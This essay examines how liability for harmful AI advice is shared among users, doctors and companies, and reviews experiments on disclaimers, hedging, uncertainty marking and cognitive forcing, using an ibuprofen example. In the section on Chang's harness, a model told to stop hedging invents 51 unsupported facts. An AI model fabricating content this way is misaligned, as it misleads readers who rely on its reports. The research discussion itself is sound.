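When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, the company argued that he had broken its rules. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI cited its age limit, its ban on discussing self-harm and its clause that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

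The number of referrals could matter even if the court gives no weight to the terms, because OpenAI can use it to argue that the user had good advice and did not take it. The family can answer that if 100 referrals had no effect, the company needed to do something else.

In many places, a court that finds both sides at fault divides the loss. If the loss is *L* and the user's share of the fault is *f*, a user in California recovers

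(1 − *f*) · *L*.

Florida uses the same formula for most negligence claims, but the user gets nothing if *f* is more than one half. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, observers left about 64% of the responsibility with a person who had followed selfish advice from an AI. If a jury divided the fault for a $100,000 kidney injury in the same way, the user would recover about $36,000 in California and nothing in Florida. Those observers were judging selfishness and had not heard about the company behind the AI, so a real jury might well assign the user less of the fault. Still, the calculation shows that even a notice that doesn't work as a waiver could save a company a lot of money if it persuades the jury that the user should have known better.

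### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor who uses AI has no comparable way to pass the decision on. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out how American negligence law would probably treat a doctor in different situations. Courts mostly compare the doctor's conduct with standard care, which is what a competent doctor would normally do. The table covers the situations in which the patient is harmed.

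| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Probably liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which was wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Standard care, which was right | Rejected it | Yes |
| Unusual care, which was right | Rejected it and gave standard care | No |
| Unusual care, which was wrong | Followed it | Yes |

In every row, liability depends on whether the doctor followed standard care, regardless of what the AI advised. A cautious doctor would therefore use AI to confirm ordinary decisions and ignore it when it suggests something unusual, which is also when it could help the most. Standard care can change, though. If most doctors start using a particular AI system, a doctor who doesn't use it may have to explain why.

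Juries may not follow this scheme. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more leniently for accepting that advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the doctor more leniently for rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

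A later experiment found that AI can make a doctor's legal position worse. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50.0% sided with the patient, which was not significantly lower than with no AI.

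Doctors who know this have a reason to defer to the software even when they doubt it. They could order another scan to be safe, much as makers of prescribing software add alerts. Patients who had a needless scan because of a false alarm would rarely appear in court.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that when a radiologist had overruled the AI, telling jurors how often it raised false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. A general notice that the AI can make mistakes might not have this effect. An error rate gives jurors a specific reason to think that a careful radiologist could have disagreed with the AI, so publishing error rates could protect doctors who use their own judgment.

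Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a clinician who has the final say over an AI's recommendation may be held legally liable for its mistakes, even with little influence over how the system works. This is a legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone. An injured patient can identify the doctor and knows roughly what doctors should do. To sue the developer, the patient may need to find a defect in software that few people outside the company can examine.

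However, the individual doctor often doesn't pay. Holm and colleagues point out that a patient in England could sue the hospital trust as the doctor's employer, or for failing to provide a safe system of care. The trust and its insurers would then bear the loss, although the doctor might still face an investigation and a damaged reputation. A hospital is also better able than a junior doctor to test software before buying it and to negotiate who pays for its errors.

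### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues would avoid much of this by compensating patients without asking who was to blame. A patient harmed by care that involved AI may not know whether to sue the hospital, the developer or both, and finding out makes an already expensive claim more expensive. In New Zealand's no-fault scheme, claims handlers gather the evidence and send the patient a decision, which the patient can appeal. General taxation and a levy on workers fund the compensation for injuries caused by treatment.

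The usual objection to no-fault schemes is cost. In 2005 New Zealand stopped requiring patients to prove an error, which gave more people compensation but also made medical injuries more expensive for the scheme. A no-fault scheme must still decide which injuries were unexpected, and it may weaken the incentive to be careful, since nobody has to defend a mistake in court. It could restore some of that incentive by charging developers more when their systems cause more claims.

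### Rules that depend on someone checking

Some regulators decide how closely to examine software partly by asking whether a person can check it. Under a 2016 US law, certain decision support software is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. A typical example is a system that warns a doctor about combining ibuprofen and lisinopril and shows the evidence.

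In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, which had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This should give software makers less reason to pad a clear answer with alternatives that no doctor would choose.

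The exemption depends on whether a professional *can* review the advice, and the experiments with medical students and radiologists suggest that many won't review it well enough. The exemption doesn't protect makers from lawsuits. It also applies only to software for professionals, so a company can't use it for a patient's chatbot by telling the patient to check the advice. Whether such a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on how the company intends people to use it. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers note that an FDA advisory committee is considering this question for mental health tools that use generative AI.

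Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about ibuprofen.

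Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. When the rules apply, making overseers aware that a system can be wrong may not be enough. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong. A company would learn more by testing whether overseers catch errors than by only reminding them to look.

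European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Holm and colleagues explain that, under official guidance, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a hospital could not meet this requirement by having a clerk click "approve". But the right concerns decisions that an organisation makes about someone, so it doesn't help a person who decides for themselves after reading a chatbot's answer.

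### Laws that limit disclaimers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further than any of these rules in stopping a company from contracting out of liability. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. According to its preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

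The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, although a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. A court can also reduce the compensation if the person was partly at fault, so a user who ignored a notice might still receive less.

The preamble also says that information is not a product, which gives chatbot companies another possible defence. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of the intended two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would probably cite this case, although it arose under the old directive and a chatbot that composes advice for one person differs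 from a printed column.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make companies liable when their chatbots give substantive advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give. A company could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026.

If it became law, companies would have a strong incentive to refuse medical and legal questions, including ones they could answer well. The line between information and licensed advice is hard to draw. The warning on an ibuprofen packet is plainly information, and telling a particular person which painkiller to take looks more like advice, but a useful answer about lisinopril and diuretics falls in between. A company worried about damages would probably avoid anything close to advice, leaving people who can't reach a pharmacist with less help than they have now.

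### Who bears the loss

The table shows who bears the loss under each rule. The FDA's exemption and Article 14 govern how companies make and sell software, but they don't determine who compensates an injured person.

| Rule | Does telling the user to check move the loss? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' terms of use | On paper, but often not for physical injury | The user, if a court upholds the terms |
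| Careless misinformation, as in the Air Canada case | Not in that case, where relying on the chatbot was reasonable | The company |
| Libel, as in the Walters case | Partly, because warnings affect whether readers believe the output | The person defamed, or a publisher who repeats the claim without checking |
| US claims for physical injury by a chatbot | Undecided, though a notice may increase the user's share of the fault | The user, the company or both |
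| Medical negligence | No, because the doctor must still give proper care | The doctor's employer or insurer if care fell short, otherwise the patient |
| No-fault compensation, as in New Zealand | No, because fault doesn't matter | Workers and taxpayers, for injuries caused by treatment |
| US exemption for decision support | It can remove FDA review if a professional can check the advice | Not decided by this rule |
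| Article 14 of the EU AI Act (postponed) | No, because the company must design for effective oversight | Not decided by this rule |
| EU Product Liability Directive (new products after 9 December 2026) | No, but a careless user may receive less | The company, if the chatbot counts as a defective product |
| New York's Senate Bill 7263, if enacted | No, a notice that the chatbot is a machine would not be enough | The company |

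## Ways of answering that leave less to the user

A company can also try to prevent bad outcomes by changing the answers. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, most of which reduce how often people follow wrong advice. But some also make people reject good advice or spend longer on the answer.

### Saying what would change the advice

The simplest change is to make a recommendation and name the facts that would reverse it, as in "unless you take a diuretic, have kidney disease or are 60 or over".

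No published experiment seems to have compared this kind of answer with a plain or hedged one. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar approach, showing users which conclusions depend on assumptions, but does not test it.

A condition helps only people who know whether it applies to them. Someone whose tablets combine lisinopril with a diuretic might wrongly ignore the warning. The model also has to pick the right conditions. A list of three suggests that nothing else matters, so leaving out an important fourth could be worse than giving no list.

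### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured over-reliance and under-reliance in the 400-person experiment mentioned earlier. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

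One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw a version with red and pink highlighting on the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence. The fourth saw an argument for one option that didn't name the option, or the steps of a calculation without the total.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards the suggested number.

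| Kind of advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| With the final answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

With plain advice on the logic questions, the two error rates added up to 90%, close to the 100% expected from someone who can't tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer lowered the total to 73%, and it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. Withholding the answer and highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance on these questions. They seemed to increase under-reliance, though the increase could be due to chance.

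Withholding the total worked badly for the jars. The errors added up to 100%, probably because many people didn't bother to finish the calculation. People who saw this version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because other experiments found that disclaimers did little. This one told people what to do, and they saw it only a few times, after working out their own answer. Its benefit did not carry over to the jars, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. With so many comparisons, one good result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer.

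### Marking the exact claim in doubt

Highlighting shows that a word is doubtful but not what might be wrong with it. U-Lens, a system that Mei and colleagues presented in July 2026, tries to show both. It breaks a long answer into claims, which can be as small as a date or as large as a passage. It then estimates the chance that each claim is supported by the facts, and ranks the claims by

priority = 1 − P(supported).

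It handles contradictions within the text separately. When the user selects a claim, a card shows what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

In the test, 18 people each checked two AI-written texts, one with U-Lens and one with a low, medium or high confidence label on every sentence. They had five checks per text. With U-Lens they took 22.3 minutes on average, compared with 28.8 with the labels, and they found the work less demanding. They wasted an average of 0.13 checks on correct claims with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels.

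People judged claims correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the claims they checked with U-Lens were real errors, yet they still misjudged about a quarter of them. U-Lens made errors easier to find, but people still had to decide whether each claim they checked was wrong.

It also drew attention away from everything it hadn't marked. One participant said of an unmarked sentence containing an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Prescribing software carries the same risk when it misses a dangerous drug. Eight of the 18 participants also thought the explanations were too long or repetitive. The participants had been told to check the text, and the researchers had chosen texts with a moderate number of errors, so someone with a sore back who reads a mostly correct answer may gain less from the marking.

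### Making the wording match the model's confidence

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to make models word their claims according to how sure they are. The instructions describe the model as good at judging its own confidence and give examples of uncertain wording. The method requires no retraining, although other researchers have used training for the same purpose.

The score for an answer with *N* claims is

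faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, from 0 to 1, as rated by another model. Confidence is roughly the share of 20 more answers to the same question that agree with the claim. If eight of the 20 agree but the model states the claim as certain, the score is 0.4. Wording that sounded 40% sure would score 1.

Without instructions, the models scored about 0.5 or less on average. MetaFaith raised their average scores by up to 0.30, and by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking them to express uncertainty. Accuracy barely changed. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the MetaFaith answers helped people make better decisions.

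The method also can't help when a model is consistently wrong, because the most faithful wording is then a flat statement of the mistake.

### Asking a question before answering

A chatbot can ask the user for missing facts, but the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people check an answer less carefully after responding to its questions.

Each of 180 participants faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. For instance, one answer suggested a lock the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but it would arrive in two weeks and they needed it within one.

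People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% of those who hadn't been asked anything. But they also accepted 52% of the flawed answers, compared with 39%. They spent 55 seconds on average reading an answer instead of 81. (Rejecting a correct answer wasn't always under-reliance, because some people simply preferred another option.)

The assistant's questions seem to have made people feel that the topics it asked about were settled. People accepted 60% of the flawed answers when the assistant had asked about the part of the decision that contained the mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The answers also matched the preferences people had just stated, which may explain some of the difference.

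The researchers kept the number of errors the same in both groups, but a useful question should prevent some. If *e*₀ is the error rate without questions and *e*₁ the rate with them, people accept fewer flawed answers overall when

0.52*e*₁ < 0.39*e*₀, or equivalently *e*₁ < 0.75*e*₀.

On these figures, the questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the errors. A question about diuretics might well do so, since the answer can change the advice. But after being asked about diuretics, the user may be less likely to notice that the chatbot never asked their age. The chatbot could reduce this risk by repeating the facts it used, such as "You told me you take no other tablets", so that the user can correct them.

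### Removing needless qualifications

Simply telling a model to stop hedging can cause other problems. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports. In one version, a reviewer agent listed possible objections, a filter agent chose those an ordinary reader would probably raise, and a writer agent saw only the chosen ones. Another model counted the needless qualifications.

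| Method | Needless qualifications | Unsupported facts | Claims kept from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The ban removed most of the qualifications, but the reports then contained 51 invented facts. Separating the agents worked much better. Chang had also tried showing the writer every objection and telling it to ignore the unlikely ones, but an objection with an estimated probability of 10% still got into a report.

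A one-sentence instruction did nearly as well on some measures. When told that it did not have to consider doubts or claims missing from the draft, the model added only one needless qualification and kept 96% of the draft's claims. The three agents are therefore worth the extra trouble mainly when a report needs to answer some objections.

By default, Chang's filter keeps an objection if its estimated probability is at least 50%. Few people would think to ask about diuretics, so the filter might drop the most important warning about ibuprofen. A filter for medical advice should also account for how much harm an omission could do. Nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with the filtered text.

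### Showing sources

A source makes an answer easier to check. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, sources are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

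People often don't open the sources, though. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants opened at least one source for 46% of answers when the assistant had asked no questions and for 37% when it had. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the source. Quoting the relevant line from the ibuprofen packet beside the claim might work better than a link, because the reader wouldn't have to look for it.

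### Asking people to decide first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

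When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with one of the forcing methods. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it). Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. The three methods did not differ significantly.

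Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) leaves open whether deciding first reduces harmful reliance or just strengthens a wrong first answer.

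For doctors, the order may matter less than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which some doctors saw an AI's diagnosis first and others gave their own first. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also leaves more work to the user, at least at first. A doctor has the training to do this, but someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe usually doesn't know, and making them guess first could annoy them without helping.

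### When a firm answer does better than a hedged one

The main objection to firmer answers is that people are more likely to follow a wrong answer when it is firm, as they were in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But hedges also make people less likely to follow good advice, so the better policy depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Let the plain advice stand for a firm policy and the highlighted advice for a hedged one. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the share of bad decisions about whether to follow it is

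(1 − *e*) · under-reliance + *e* · over-reliance.

The table gives the number of bad decisions per 100 pieces of advice, assuming that the user had a different answer in mind, that people react the same way at both error rates, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The last row is for a hypothetical model that hedges only when it is wrong.

| Policy | 10% of advice wrong | 60% of advice wrong |
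|---|---|---|
| Firm | 30.6 good rejected + 5.6 bad followed = 36.2 | 13.6 + 33.6 = 47.2 |
| Hedged | 43.2 good rejected + 3.8 bad followed = 47.0 | 19.2 + 22.8 = 42.0 |
| Hedged only when wrong | 30.6 good rejected + 3.8 bad followed = 34.4 | 13.6 + 22.8 = 36.4 |

The hedged policy is better than the firm one only when more than about 44% of the advice is wrong. The figures are uncertain because the difference in under-reliance could be chance, and highlighting is only a stand-in for verbal hedges. With the disclaimer's figures instead, the hedged policy would be better at every error rate, because people who saw the disclaimer made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

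The hedged policy can still be better when following bad advice would cause serious harm. At a 10% error rate, it prevents 1.8 cases of following bad advice but causes 12.6 cases of rejecting good advice, so it is better if following bad advice is more than seven times as harmful as rejecting good advice (12.6/1.8). Following bad advice about ibuprofen could easily be that much worse for a 78-year-old with weak kidneys, when rejecting good advice means only a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, but it might not be for a healthy 45-year-old.

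A model can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so the last row isn't achievable. But it can state the facts that would make its advice dangerous, which warns the people at risk without discouraging everyone else.

### The ibuprofen answer rewritten

A better answer to the person with the sore back would keep the facts, the conditions and the person's own choice apart:

| Part | Wording |
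|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Try paracetamol first, at the dose on the packet, unless you've been told to avoid it." |
| Facts | "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure. It can also harm the kidneys, mainly in people who are older, have weak kidneys or take a diuretic (water tablet)." |
| Conditions | "Don't take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it if you're 60 or over, have kidney disease or take a diuretic. Some lisinopril tablets contain one, so check the box for hydrochlorothiazide. If your back pain has no obvious cause or you feel unwell, get it checked, because it can occasionally be a sign of a kidney problem." |
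| Your choice | "If paracetamol doesn't help and none of this applies, ask a doctor or pharmacist about taking a low dose of ibuprofen for a few days. The packet says to ask first if you have high blood pressure. If they say it's safe, it's up to you whether a better night's sleep is worth a slightly higher reading." |

This answer gives the conditions its advice depends on, so it doesn't need "I'm not sure". The referral is also useful because the user knows what to ask the pharmacist. The only value judgment left to the user is about sleep and blood pressure.

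It is also much longer than "Take paracetamol for your back this week, not ibuprofen." A chatbot that first asked about age, kidney disease and other tablets could leave most of the conditions out of its answer. If it doesn't ask, some people will read only the first line, so that line should be safe for most of them to act on alone. Here, they would take paracetamol, which the NHS suggests trying first.
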